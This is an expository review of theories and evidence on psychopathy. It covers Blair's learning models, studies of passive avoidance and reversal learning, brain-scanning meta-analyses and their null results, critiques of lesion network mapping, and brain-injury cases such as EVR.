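Many social animals stop attacking when their opponent shows submission. A dog losing a fight may roll onto its back, and the winner often breaks off. In 1995 Blair proposed that humans have something similar, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. A child who hits another child and sees a frightened or tearful face feels bad and tends to stop. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* cites evidence that a sad face can end children's aggression.

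This explains only how an attack stops once it has begun. Blair used conditioning to explain what prevents later attacks. In his theory, hitting replaces Lykken's buzzer and the victim's distress replaces the shock. After enough pairings, even thinking about hitting someone becomes unpleasant. Children can also learn this by watching someone else make a victim cry.

Earlier theorists mostly assumed that children learn morality through punishment. Blair and Morton (1995) replied in *Putting cognition into sociopathy* that children learn it best when they focus on the victim. Blair gives a reason based on conditioning in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*. A smack often comes long after the offence, and only if an adult willing to smack finds out. The smack is linked more reliably to the parent than to the offence, so the child may learn to fear the parent. The victim's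 distress comes at once, whether or not an adult is there.

A child who barely responds to other people's distress would learn little from it. He might know that hitting hurts and that adults forbid it, but the thought of hitting someone would not put him off. His weak response to distress would not make him want to hurt people. In Blair's account, he still needs a reason to offend, such as wanting money or respect that he can't easily get in other ways.

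### The integrated emotion systems model

The violence inhibition mechanism could not explain why psychopathic people also learn poorly from shocks and lost money, which involve no victim. By 2005 Blair and his colleagues had developed a broader theory, the integrated emotion systems model. Blair, Morton and colleagues describe its main parts in *Impaired decision-making on the basis of both reward and punishment information* (2006).

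Suppose four-year-old Leo wants his sister's toy, and she has cried when he snatched things before. When he thinks of snatching it, his temporal cortex represents the act. His amygdala has linked snatching to her crying, so it signals that something unpleasant will follow. The vmPFC represents this expected outcome as a value, which Leo's brain can weigh against the pleasure of having the toy. In this model, the insula also helps store how pleasant or unpleasant things feel.

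In *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, Blair (2007) argues that two of these steps are impaired in psychopathic people. The amygdala sends the vmPFC too little information about the victim's likely distress, and the vmPFC uses that information poorly. Leo would then snatch the toy because hardly anything would deter him.

### A worked example of slow learning and weak distress

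Psychologists often describe such learning with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. As Pauli and Lockwood (2022), in *The computational psychiatry of antisocial behaviour and psychopathy*, explain, people learn when an outcome differs from what they expected. The difference is the prediction error, and the learning rate determines how far it changes their expectation. For harmful acts, the rule is:

V(new) = V + a(L − V)

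V is the aversion attached to the act, a is the learning rate, and L is how strongly the child feels the victim's distress. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Three children start with no aversion to snatching (V = 0), and each repeatedly makes another child cry by snatching. The first child feels the distress fully (L = 1) and has a learning rate of a = 0.3. After one pairing, V is 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30. After the second, it is 0.30 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.51. The steps get smaller as the crying becomes less surprising. The second child feels the same distress but learns more slowly (a = 0.1). The third learns at the ordinary rate but feels the distress weakly (L = 0.3).

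| Number of pairings | Ordinary child (a = 0.3, L = 1) | Slow learner (a = 0.1, L = 1) | Weak distress (a = 0.3, L = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

After one pairing, the slow learner and the child with weak distress have almost the same aversion. After 20, the slow learner has nearly caught up with the ordinary child, but the aversion of the child with weak distress has stopped growing at 0.30. More pairings would therefore help only the slow learner.

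The slow learner would be upset the first time he made someone cry, but the child with weak distress would not. If the slow learner had a low learning rate for everything, he would also take longer to learn from losing sweets and to adjust when an act's consequences changed. The child with weak distress could do both at the usual speed.

Blair considered three possible faults in the amygdala. It might receive a weak signal, its cells might respond too little to a normal signal, or they might be poor at forming connections. The first two correspond to a low L and the third to a low a. Blair doubted that researchers would soon be able to tell them apart.

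Computer models of people's choices may help separate how quickly someone learns from how sensitive they are to the size of a gain or loss. *Action initiation and punishment learning differ from childhood to adolescence* compared models that could estimate the two separately, using a learning task given to 742 young people aged 9 to 18. But the participants won and lost points, so the results don't show how strongly they felt a victim's distress.

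Moul, Robinson and Livesey (2021), in *Antisocial Learning*, suggest instead that children with callous-unemotional traits average outcomes over a longer stretch of past experience. Suppose a boy has snatched toys nine times without upsetting anyone, and the tenth child cries. He would expect tears half the time if he averaged over the last two occasions, but only a tenth of the time if he averaged over all ten. With the longer average, he could respond normally to crying and still give it little weight when deciding whether to snatch again.

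### Passive avoidance and reversal learning

In passive avoidance tasks, participants learn by trial and error which responses to withhold to avoid punishment. The best-known study, *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (Newman and Kosson, 1986), tested 60 white male prisoners, using money as reward and punishment. The psychopathic prisoners did worse than the others only when they could also win money. This fits Newman's attention theory better than Blair's theory, because people who can't link an act to its punishment should do badly even when their only goal is to avoid punishment.

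Later results are less clear. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* compared non-offenders with two groups of violent offenders who had antisocial personality disorder, one with psychopathy and one without. Both offender groups tended to make more passive avoidance errors than the non-offenders, but the difference among the three groups fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). Poor avoidance may therefore be common among violent offenders generally. *The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and Passive Avoidance Learning* found that offenders living in the community made more errors if they had higher psychopathy scores, but differences in intelligence complicated this relation.

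Blair and Morton's team used a different task to test whether the problem is limited to punishment. They recruited 21 men with PCL-R scores of at least 30 and 19 with scores of 20 or less from English prisons. The men repeatedly chose between two pictures, such as a duck and a raccoon, that each won or lost them a fixed number of points. They had to learn which picture won more points or lost fewer.

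| Choice | Errors, psychopathic group | Errors, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Between two losses | 22.4% | 8.9% |
| Between two gains | 13.3% | 8.4% |
| Between a gain and a loss | 8.8% | 4.0% |

The psychopathic men did worse on all three kinds of choice, especially when both options meant losing points. Factor 1 accounted for the relation between psychopathy and these errors, and adding Factor 2 did not improve the prediction. The result supports the integrated emotion systems model, which allows for poor learning from both reward and punishment. But the study had 40 men, so its estimates are imprecise. In Lykken's study, however, psychopathic participants learned a rewarded route at the usual speed.

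In reversal learning, a choice that used to win begins to lose, and the participant has to switch. *Risky decisions and response reversal* reported that psychopathic prisoners were worse at switching than other prisoners. According to Blair, psychopathic adults have trouble even when a choice changes from always winning to never winning. Children with psychopathic tendencies can adapt to this obvious change but have trouble with subtler ones.

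Blair suggests three reasons why the difficulty with reversal might be greater in adults. Genes might affect the frontal lobes and the amygdala separately, a poorly working amygdala might disrupt the development of the frontal lobes, or years of drug use might damage the frontal lobes. If drug use is responsible, this difficulty shows little about why the adults failed to learn from other people's distress as children.

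Psychopathic traits can affect learning too subtly to change a person's overall score. In *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019) found no difference in overall performance between Japanese students with stronger and weaker psychopathic traits, but their model suggested that those with stronger traits learned less from avoiding a loss.

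None of these tasks includes a victim. They can show that psychopathic people learn poorly from their own gains and losses, but they don't test Blair's central claim, which is about other people's distress. Pauli and Lockwood describe a study that comes a little closer to testing it, in which participants learned which choices would benefit someone else. Older adults with stronger psychopathic traits were slower to learn to help others, but younger adults were not. This task still tested learning from another person's reward, which may differ from learning from their suffering.

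### Callous-unemotional traits in childhood

Blair's theory predicts that a weak response to distress comes before callous behaviour, so studies that follow children over time test it better than studies of adult prisoners. Rachael Bedford and colleagues reported in 2015 that five-week-old babies who preferred looking at a ball to a face tended to have more callous-unemotional traits at two and a half. A baby who looks less at faces has fewer chances to learn from them. But the study did not measure responses to distress, and the babies were too young to have learned much about harming people.

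Blair also cites work by Adrian Raine and colleagues on boys at high risk of antisocial behaviour. The boys who learned more readily to associate a signal with something unpleasant were more likely to do well later. In ordinary samples, less fearful children tend to develop a weaker conscience. Both findings fit Blair's theory and Lykken's equally well, because neither separates fear of punishment from distress at someone else's suffering.

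Genes seem to play a large part in callous-unemotional traits. Researchers estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Blair describes a study of about 3,500 twin pairs in which the heritability of strong callous-unemotional traits was 67 per cent at ages seven and nine. This figure concerns differences between the children in that population, so it does not mean that genes cause two-thirds of any one child's callousness, or that parenting cannot change it.

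Blair thinks abuse is unlikely to be the root cause of psychopathy, because abuse usually makes people respond more strongly to threats, whereas psychopathic people tend to respond less. This argument works better for primary psychopaths than for the anxious, volatile secondary type.

Parenting also seems to matter, though researchers disagree about how. Blair cites a 1997 study by Wootton and colleagues as evidence that good parenting reduces antisocial behaviour in most children but not in those with callous-unemotional traits. His theory predicts this, because a parent who says "look how sad you've made her" relies on the child's response to sadness.

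More recent studies suggest that warmth can still influence the traits themselves. Warm parents may simply pass on genes for warmth, so the most useful studies separate genes from upbringing. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 adopted children and their families. Antisocial behaviour in the biological mothers predicted callous-unemotional behaviour in the children, even though the mothers had little or no contact with them. This link was weaker or absent when the adoptive mothers often gave positive reinforcement, such as praise. In 2018 Rebecca Waller and colleagues compared identical twins and found that the twin whose parents treated them less warmly tended to be more callous-unemotional. Genes cannot explain a difference between identical twins, but parents may also show less warmth to an unaffectionate child.

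If parental warmth does reduce callousness, children may have another way to learn not to harm people. A child who is not moved much by a stranger's tears might still care about pleasing a parent. Blair's rule would then describe only part of moral learning.

### Low fear as a rival explanation

In Lykken's theory, a fearless child keeps hitting others because the prospect of punishment doesn't worry him, while in Blair's, a child keeps hitting others because their distress doesn't bother him. A child could have one problem without the other. For example, if he dreaded being sent to his room but felt nothing when his sister cried, he would hit her only when no adult was likely to find out.

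The theories make different predictions about reward and about rules. Low fear should leave learning from reward intact, but the results with the duck and the raccoon contradict this. Low fear should also weaken obedience to every rule that adults enforce by punishment, whereas Blair expected a particular problem with rules against harm. Researchers have tested Blair's prediction by asking psychopathic people to distinguish moral rules from conventions.

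Abigail Marsh's *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (2013) offers a way to combine the two theories. She argues that the amygdala helps to create an internal representation of fear, which people use both to feel afraid and to recognise fear in others. A single fault could then make a child both fearless and unresponsive to a frightened face.

Attention could explain part of this too, because children with psychopathic traits recognise fear in faces better when someone tells them to look at the eyes. Marsh replies that psychopathic people also have trouble recognising fear in voices and written statements, which involve no eyes. Her proposal does not explain as easily why they might respond weakly to sadness.

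### Weak impulse control

Someone may have learned to dislike hurting people and still lash out before that aversion can stop him. In terms of the learning rule, V would be normal but have too little influence on his actions. Psychologists measure this kind of control with tasks in which participants press a button for most signals but have to hold back for a few.

Gillespie, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, pooled 17 studies with 1,394 adults and found a correlation of -0.143 between psychopathy and the ability to hold back a response (confidence interval -0.250 to -0.034). The correlation accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. They doubted that poor inhibition is a central feature of psychopathy. They left out tasks with rewards and punishments, such as Newman and Kosson's, so their result concerns self-control more than learning.

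A larger meta-analysis, *Executive functions in psychopathy*, covered 50 studies with 5,694 participants and included planning and working memory as well as inhibition. Overall performance was slightly worse in psychopathy, but the deficit was specific to lifestyle and antisocial traits. People with strong interpersonal and affective traits showed no deficit and sometimes did better than others. Gillespie and colleagues found no significant difference between the traits, perhaps because they had fewer studies to compare.

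Poor impulse control may therefore help explain someone like Dean, who acts rashly and regrets it, but it does not explain Martin well. It also explains reactive aggression, such as hitting someone in a rage, better than instrumental aggression, such as planning a mugging. Blair notes that psychopathic people are at higher risk of both, and he accepts that some of them have problems with inhibition that a faulty amygdala cannot easily explain.

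### The paralimbic theory

In 2006 the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl proposed that psychopathy involves a much wider set of connected brain regions, the paralimbic system. Besides the amygdala and vmPFC, this system includes the anterior and posterior cingulate cortex, the insula, the temporal pole and the parahippocampal gyrus (Deming and Koenigs, 2020, *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*). Some patients with damage to parts of this system have problems similar to those of psychopathic people.

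A fault across so many regions could affect attention as well as emotion, so the theory can account for results that a fault in the amygdala alone does not easily explain. But it is harder to disprove, because unusual activity in any of the regions could be taken to support it. It also gives a less detailed account than Blair's theory of how a child would come to harm others without being put off by their distress. Both theories predict a less active amygdala, but Deming and Koenigs found no sign of this when they pooled 25 brain-scanning studies.

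## What brain scans show about the amygdala and prefrontal cortex

Deming and Koenigs, who included only studies that searched the whole brain, found that higher psychopathy was associated with more activity in the amygdala. Researchers who examined only the amygdala had more often found it less active in psychopathic people. The two approaches can produce different findings partly because of what scanners measure and how researchers test the results.

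### What MRI measures

Structural MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) produces a still picture of the brain, which researchers use to measure the volume of a region such as the amygdala, or the thickness and surface area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which increases a few seconds after the nerve cells in an area become more active, so it measures brain activity indirectly and rather slowly.

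Functional MRI also depends on comparisons. To study fear, researchers might subtract the amygdala's response to neutral faces from its response to fearful ones, then check whether the difference is smaller in people with higher psychopathy scores. A small difference could mean that the amygdala responds weakly to fearful faces or strongly to neutral ones.

A functional scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, called voxels. In a whole-brain test, researchers test each one. With 50,000 voxels and the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would make about 2,500 look significant, so researchers use a much stricter threshold and miss many small differences. In a region-of-interest test, they choose one region in advance, average its voxels and run a single test. This makes small differences easier to detect, but only in that region. False positives become more likely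 if researchers try several regions, or several ways of drawing a region's border, and report only the one that gave a significant result.

### The studies behind the standard picture

In 2001 Kiehl and his colleagues scanned eight psychopathic prisoners, eight other prisoners and eight men with no criminal record while they memorised and recognised neutral and unpleasant words. In most people, emotional words produce extra activity in the amygdala and several regions connected to it. The psychopathic prisoners showed less of this extra activity, and more activity than the others in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes.

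In 2009, Yaling Yang, Adrian Raine and colleagues compared the amygdalas of 27 psychopathic people with those of 32 others. In the psychopathic group, the amygdala was about 17 per cent smaller on the left side and 19 per cent smaller on the right, and parts of its surface were a different shape.

In 2011, Julian Motzkin and colleagues studied the connection between the amygdala and the vmPFC in 20 psychopathic and 20 non-psychopathic prisoners. While the men lay at rest, activity in the two regions rose and fell together less closely in the psychopathic group. In a smaller group of prisoners, the researchers also found signs that the psychopathic men had a weaker fibre bundle between the vmPFC and the front of the temporal lobe, where the amygdala lies.

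These results fit Blair's theory well. But the groups were small, and other researchers have found the reverse. Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, reported a stronger amygdala response in psychopathic prisoners as they learned which signal came before a shock.

### Counting the null results

Deming later led two reviews that counted every relevant test, including region-of-interest tests. The first, in 2022, covered the amygdala. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), the second, reports that at least 76.5 per cent of the relationships in the first review between psychopathy and the amygdala's activity or volume were null.

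The second review covered 101 studies of adults and three regions on the inner surface of the frontal lobes: the vmPFC; the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect errors and respond to pain; and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people think about themselves and others. Of 1,573 tests, 85.4 per cent were null. The table shows the 1,322 tests of brain activity.

| Region | Tests | Null | Less activity with higher psychopathy | More activity with higher psychopathy |
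|---|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC | 455 | 406 | 34 | 15 |
| Anterior cingulate | 434 | 361 | 45 | 28 |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | 433 | 368 | 34 | 31 |

If psychopathy had no relation to activity in these regions, chance would produce about 11 significant results in each direction for each region. The actual numbers are higher, so they are probably not all flukes, although selective publication could account for some of the significant results. In the vmPFC, more of these results show reduced activity than increased activity, as Blair's theory predicts. In the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the two are almost evenly split.

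The locations were inconsistent too. Researchers had reported 14 points where people with higher total scores had less vmPFC activity, but when Deming and colleagues plotted a small sphere around each point, only four spheres lay mostly inside the vmPFC. Studies that asked people to empathise found reduced vmPFC activity more often than other studies, but three of the studies with significant results came from the same research group and probably shared participants.

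Nearly a third of the structural studies linked higher total psychopathy scores to less grey matter in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but only one of the eight largest did.

Counting tests gives more weight to studies that report many of them. One deception study with 16 participants supplied 50 of the 455 vmPFC tests, and all 50 were null. Leaving it out would lower the proportion of null results only from 89 to 88 per cent. The review also left out connectivity, so it does not bear on Motzkin's result.

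### Why small studies produce so many null results

Scanning studies are often too small to detect a modest relation. If the true correlation between psychopathy and amygdala activity were -0.2, for example, a study of 40 people would probably miss it.

Statisticians first convert the correlation to a scale on which chance errors follow a bell curve. On this scale, called Fisher's *z*, a correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.203. With 40 people, the standard error, or typical size of a chance error, is 1/√(40 − 3) = 0.164. To be significant, a result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. That is 0.322 on this scale, or a correlation of 0.31. The expected result of 0.203 is 0.73 standard errors below that threshold. Chance error raises a result by at least that much about 23 per cent of the time.

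The team would therefore miss a real relation about three times out of four. When they did find it, they would overestimate its strength, because a correlation would have to be at least 0.31 to be significant. They would need 194 people to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the relation. If they searched the whole brain with the original sample and a significance threshold of 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, their chance of detecting it at any given voxel would fall to about 2 per cent.

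The functional studies of the vmPFC averaged 63 participants, which makes many of their null results weak evidence on their own. The largest third of these studies are more informative because they averaged 123 participants, which gives a single test about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Only 18 per cent of their tests were significant, compared with 6 per cent in the smallest third, which averaged 22 participants.

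A true correlation of about 0.1 would produce similar percentages, roughly 20 per cent in the larger studies and 7 per cent in the smaller ones, but nearly all the significant results in the larger studies would then point the same way. Instead, a quarter of these studies found less vmPFC activity in people with higher total scores, and a fifth found more. Any consistent relation between psychopathy and vmPFC activity is probably very weak or limited to certain tasks.

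This comparison is rough because the studies used different thresholds and tested several results on the same people. Deming and colleagues think even the largest studies were probably too small, since reliable links between personality and the brain may require hundreds or thousands of participants. Longer scans may also help. McIntosh (2026), in *Commentary on Ooi et al. 2025*, welcomes evidence that they make research linking brain activity to behaviour more reliable.

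### Null results missing from reviews

Many results were null, yet brain abnormalities in psychopathy came to seem well established. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, looked for an explanation of this mismatch in the review articles that most readers rely on. They checked 38 structural studies of people assessed with the PCL-R or its short version against 45 reviews that covered such research.

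| | Original studies | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All structural results | 507 of 791 null (64%) | 90 of 1,001 null (9%) |
| Results for the amygdala | 6 of 13 null (46%) | 3 of 116 null (3%) |

The reviews contain more results than the original studies because different reviewers cited the same results. If reviewers had cited null and positive results for the amygdala equally often, about 54 of the 116 amygdala results they cited would have been null.

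This bias can arise even if a reviewer cites the relevant studies and correctly describes every result they mention. In 2009 Michael Craig and colleagues examined the fibre bundle that Motzkin later studied, and one of their four results was significant. A reviewer who mentioned only that result would make the evidence look more consistent than it was.

Jalava and colleagues tested whether reviewers might also have had a good reason to be selective, such as concentrating on regions that matter to theories of psychopathy. They removed the exploratory studies, which had searched the brain without a particular theory in mind, and about two-thirds of the remaining results were still null. Reviewers also left out most of the null results for the amygdala, even though it is central to the main theories.

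The 13 amygdala results also varied in kind. Seven were significant: four showed a smaller amygdala, one showed a larger one, one showed a nonlinear relation, and one concerned its shape. Yang's team produced two of the four reductions and the shape result.

Lawyers have presented brain scans of psychopathic defendants in American courts, including at death-penalty hearings. Reviewers who recommended using this research in forensic work were no more accurate than those interested only in theory. *Psychopathy: Neurohype and Its Consequences* (2021) reports the same bias towards positive amygdala findings among forensic commentators.

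### Whether scattered findings belong to one network

Some researchers think the scans do contain a consistent pattern, but that studying single regions hides it. Differences in separate brain regions might disrupt the same network and so affect behaviour in similar ways.

A team tested this idea in 2024 by pooling 23 functional studies that compared 534 psychopathic people with nearly 600 others. They first looked for places in the brain where the studies agreed and found none. No spot appeared in more than two studies.

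They then took the 399 points where the studies had reported differences and used resting scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which other regions normally rise and fall in activity along with each study's points. The resulting maps overlapped much more than the points themselves, and some regions appeared in the maps of 20 of the 23 studies. The researchers named the shared pattern the Psychopathy Network. It included the anterior cingulate, the insula, parts of the frontal lobes, the thalamus and the cerebellum. The amygdala and vmPFC were not among its main hubs.

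This result is less impressive than it looks, because the method tends to produce overlap whatever points it starts from. Similarly, if someone picked 23 groups of towns at random and listed the airports with direct flights to each group, the same few hubs would appear on most of the lists because of how the airline network is organized, and their appearance would reveal little about the towns.

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed mathematically why this happens. Researchers developed the method for brain injuries, or lesions, and later extended it to points from scans. In its simplest form, it reduces to one formula:

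map = sum of (M × C)

M records where each person's or study's points are in the brain, and C is the table of connections in healthy people. Multiplying them selects the rows of C for those points, and the sum adds those rows together. C is the same for every disorder. As researchers add more points from different parts of the brain, the map comes to resemble the total of all the rows, which shows how well connected each region is.

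When van den Heuvel and colleagues moved the points in published studies to random places, they got nearly the same maps. They also compared 102 published networks for conditions ranging from addiction to migraine, and found the insula, anterior cingulate and frontal cortex in as many as 74 per cent of them. These regions are also prominent in the Psychopathy Network.

The problem is worse in the psychopathy analysis because each study contributed about 17 points on average, so each study's map included connections from many parts of the brain. The team also counted a region as connected if its *t* value, a measure of how clearly a connection differs from zero, was above 5. With 1,000 healthy people, even a connection averaging only 0.16 standard deviations above zero would pass.

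As further support, the team reported a correlation of 0.50 between their network and a map based on 17 brain injuries linked to antisocial behaviour. This is not strong evidence of a shared cause, because both maps came from the same method. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between published maps for post-traumatic stress disorder and for cognitive decline in Parkinson's disease.

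Researchers disagree about whether the method can be fixed. Luca Cocchi, who worked on the critique, told The Transmitter in *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* that it was "probably not salvageable". Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who use the method to choose targets for brain stimulation, reanalysed their own data and concluded that it finds differences between disorders. They argue that researchers can allow for the overlap by comparing each disorder's map with maps of other disorders (Askham, 2026, *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). Van den Heuvel replies that extra tests cannot solve a problem that comes from using a single table of connections.

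Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, take a position between these two. They moved each set of injuries to random places 10,000 times and kept only the regions that appeared more often in the real map than in the random ones. The visual cortex remained for injuries that had damaged sight, as it should, but no regions remained for migraine. Their test also works with points from functional scans.

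The psychopathy study did not report a comparison with randomly placed points. Until someone makes one, the Psychopathy Network is an interesting hypothesis with little evidence for it. The study also looked for one network for interpersonal and affective traits and another for antisocial traits, but found no significant network for either group.

### Differences in larger samples

Another response to the null results is to scan more people. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) used structural scans of 804 American prisoners. They compared 178 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with 289 who scored 20 or less.

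After adjustment for age, IQ and head size, the high scorers' cortex had a larger surface area than the other group's, by 0.39 of a standard deviation. If one man were picked from each group, matched on age, IQ and head size, the high scorer would have the larger surface area about 61 per cent of the time. The groups did not differ in cortical thickness. The researchers had expected to find less cortex in the high scorers, because most earlier studies had reported smaller volumes.

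Factor 1 was linked to a larger surface area in 103 of 360 regions, and Factor 2 in only three. Radecki and colleagues built a statistical model from four-fifths of the men and used it to predict the scores of the rest. Surface area accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in Factor 1 in this second group, but did not predict Factor 2. Testing a model on new people is a good safeguard against chance findings, which usually fail to predict anything outside the original sample.

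The result still gives little support to the standard account. Kiehl was one of the researchers, and the differences were largest in the part of the cortex that his paralimbic theory emphasises, but in the opposite direction from what it predicts. The team did not measure the amygdala. They found no relation between the cortex and the men's answers to an empathy questionnaire, so the larger surface area does not explain a lack of concern for others. All the men were prisoners scanned by one organisation, and other researchers have not yet repeated the finding.

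It also conflicts with some smaller studies. A meta-analysis of men with psychopathy found abnormal grey-matter volume in two parts of the left frontal lobe, one of which overlaps with the vmPFC. In 2025 Peter Pieperhoff and colleagues studied 39 psychopathic men and linked smaller brain volumes mainly to Factor 2. The two most recent results therefore conflict on both the direction of the difference and the traits associated with it. Volume and surface area are different measures, but they are closely related, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole conflict.

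### What researchers conclude

Larsen, who worked on both the 2021 and 2024 reviews, takes the most sceptical view. In Nautilus' *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths*, he argues that no reliable evidence links psychopathy to any brain abnormality, and asks why so many scientists still describe it as a disorder of brain development.

Deming and colleagues, including Larsen, are more cautious. They think researchers should take seriously the possibility that psychopathy has no consistent pattern in the brain. But they suggest that the groups may be too mixed to reveal one, since people as different as Martin and Dean can have the same total score. They recommend studying how large brain networks interact instead of measuring activity in one region at a time.

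Radecki and colleagues and the Psychopathy Network team believe that better methods are already revealing real differences. The study of 804 prisoners is the best evidence for this view, and if other researchers replicate its findings, Larsen's claim will be too strong. Even then, the evidence would not support the familiar account of an underactive amygdala and a faulty vmPFC.

The null results weaken that account more than they weaken the psychological findings. Factor 1 could be associated with a weak response to threat even if no single region looked abnormal, because the brain differences behind that response might vary from person to person. Scans also cannot show whether an unusual region causes psychopathic behaviour or results from years of behaving that way.

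## Antisocial behaviour after brain injury

Brain injuries can provide better evidence about causes than scans of offenders, because relatives and doctors can compare a person's behaviour before and after the damage. If damage to the amygdala or vmPFC left a decent person able to understand others but no longer concerned about them, that result would support Blair's theory.

The most famous case is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through the front of his brain in 1848. According to his doctor, he became rude, impatient and unreliable. However, the doctor published his main account of this change 20 years after the accident, and little other first-hand evidence survives. Gage also worked for years as a stagecoach driver in Chile, which suggests that he regained much of his self-control.

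### The case of EVR

EVR, whom some writers call Elliot, was a successful accountant with a family. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour from under his frontal lobes, and he was left with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported in 1985 that he lost his job because he was late and disorganised, then went bankrupt in an ill-judged business venture. His marriage ended, a second relationship soon failed, and he moved in with his parents.

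He still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and language, and could talk sensibly about business and the economy. But ordinary choices could take him hours. Linquist and Bartol write in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers* that he would compare restaurants' menus and seating plans, drive to each one to see how busy it was, and still be unable to choose.

Eslinger and Damasio called EVR's condition "acquired sociopathy", meaning antisocial or socially reckless behaviour that begins after brain damage. The name suggests more malice than EVR showed, since his decisions mainly harmed himself. His lack of motivation also went well beyond morality. In the mornings, nothing seemed to prompt him to wash, eat or go to work.

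### Testing what EVR knew

In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio used five tests to find out whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how to behave.

| Test | Task | EVR's result |
|---|---|---|
| Optional thinking | Think of ways to solve a social problem, such as persuading a friend to watch a different television programme | More solutions than the comparison group |
| Awareness of consequences | Say what to consider when tempted to break a social norm, for example after a bank teller pays out too much | More consequences than the comparison group |
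| Means-ends problem solving | Plan the steps towards a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood | More relevant steps than normal |
| Cartoon predictions | Choose the most likely outcome of a scene shown in pictures | Normal or better |
| Moral judgement interview | Resolve moral dilemmas and explain the answers | As sophisticated as typical adults |

These results show that EVR could work out what a sensible person might do, but not that he would do it himself, because no test required him to act, for example by handing money back to the bank teller.

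EVR needed prompting to answer the moral dilemmas, which was part of why Saver and Damasio concluded that he had trouble making choices. But Linquist and Bartol point out that Eslinger and Damasio had described him answering similar dilemmas "without hesitation", and that Saver and Damasio published no measurements of his hesitation.

### Somatic markers

Damasio proposed that EVR had lost the use of somatic markers, bodily signals that make some options feel good or bad. Suppose a man loses money to a dishonest business partner and feels sick about it. When he gets a similar offer, his brain partly recreates that feeling, and he becomes wary before he has worked out the risks. In this theory, the amygdala helps produce the original bodily response, and the vmPFC later links the thought of a similar situation to it. If his vmPFC were damaged, the man could remember the loss and describe the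 danger without feeling wary.

Damasio's team showed patients with vmPFC damage pictures of disasters, mutilation and nudity. The patients had no skin conductance response when they only looked at the pictures, but they responded normally when they described them aloud. Psychopathic offenders' brain responses changed in a similar way when researchers told them to empathise.

The team's main test was the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and repeatedly choose cards from four decks. They win money with every card, but some cards also make them lose money.

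| Decks | Gain per card | Gains over 10 cards | Average losses over 10 cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | -$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D and began to sweat slightly before choosing from A or B. Patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing from A and B and did not sweat beforehand, although they did after winning or losing. Damasio's team concluded that the patients lacked the warning signal.

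Critics have offered other explanations. If players can work out which decks are better, they may not need bodily signals to choose well. Players also win with the bad decks at first, so they have to abandon an early preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came sooner, and patients with vmPFC damage then chose about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble with reversal learning, a problem some researchers have also found in psychopathic prisoners.

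The hypothesis is also hard to test because Damasio assigns somatic markers so many roles in his writings. Linquist and Bartol count at least 38 versions. They think EVR's test results best fit a problem at the beginning or end of decision-making. He might not notice that a situation called for a decision, or he might decide and then fail to act. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) add in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that the theory does not explain why patients with vmPFC damage often form false memories or become unusually angry.

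### Reading feelings and judging harm

Groups of patients with vmPFC damage show less intact social understanding than EVR did. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 such patients with nine who had damage higher and further to the side in the frontal lobes, and with 23 healthy people. Only the vmPFC patients did worse than the healthy group at interpreting nonverbal signs of emotion.

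Schneider and Koenigs describe a similar difficulty with stories. Patients could often work out what one character believed about another's thoughts, but had trouble with questions about feelings. This suggests a problem with affective theory of mind, which EVR's mostly verbal tests may have missed. Part of the problem is attention, because patients with vmPFC damage look less at people's eyes and recognise facial emotions better when told to look there.

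In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain. In one dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the only way to silence the baby is to smother it. The patients were more likely than healthy people, or people with other brain injuries, to approve of causing one death to prevent several. Other researchers have repeated this result, and one team found that patients had weaker skin responses when they approved such acts.

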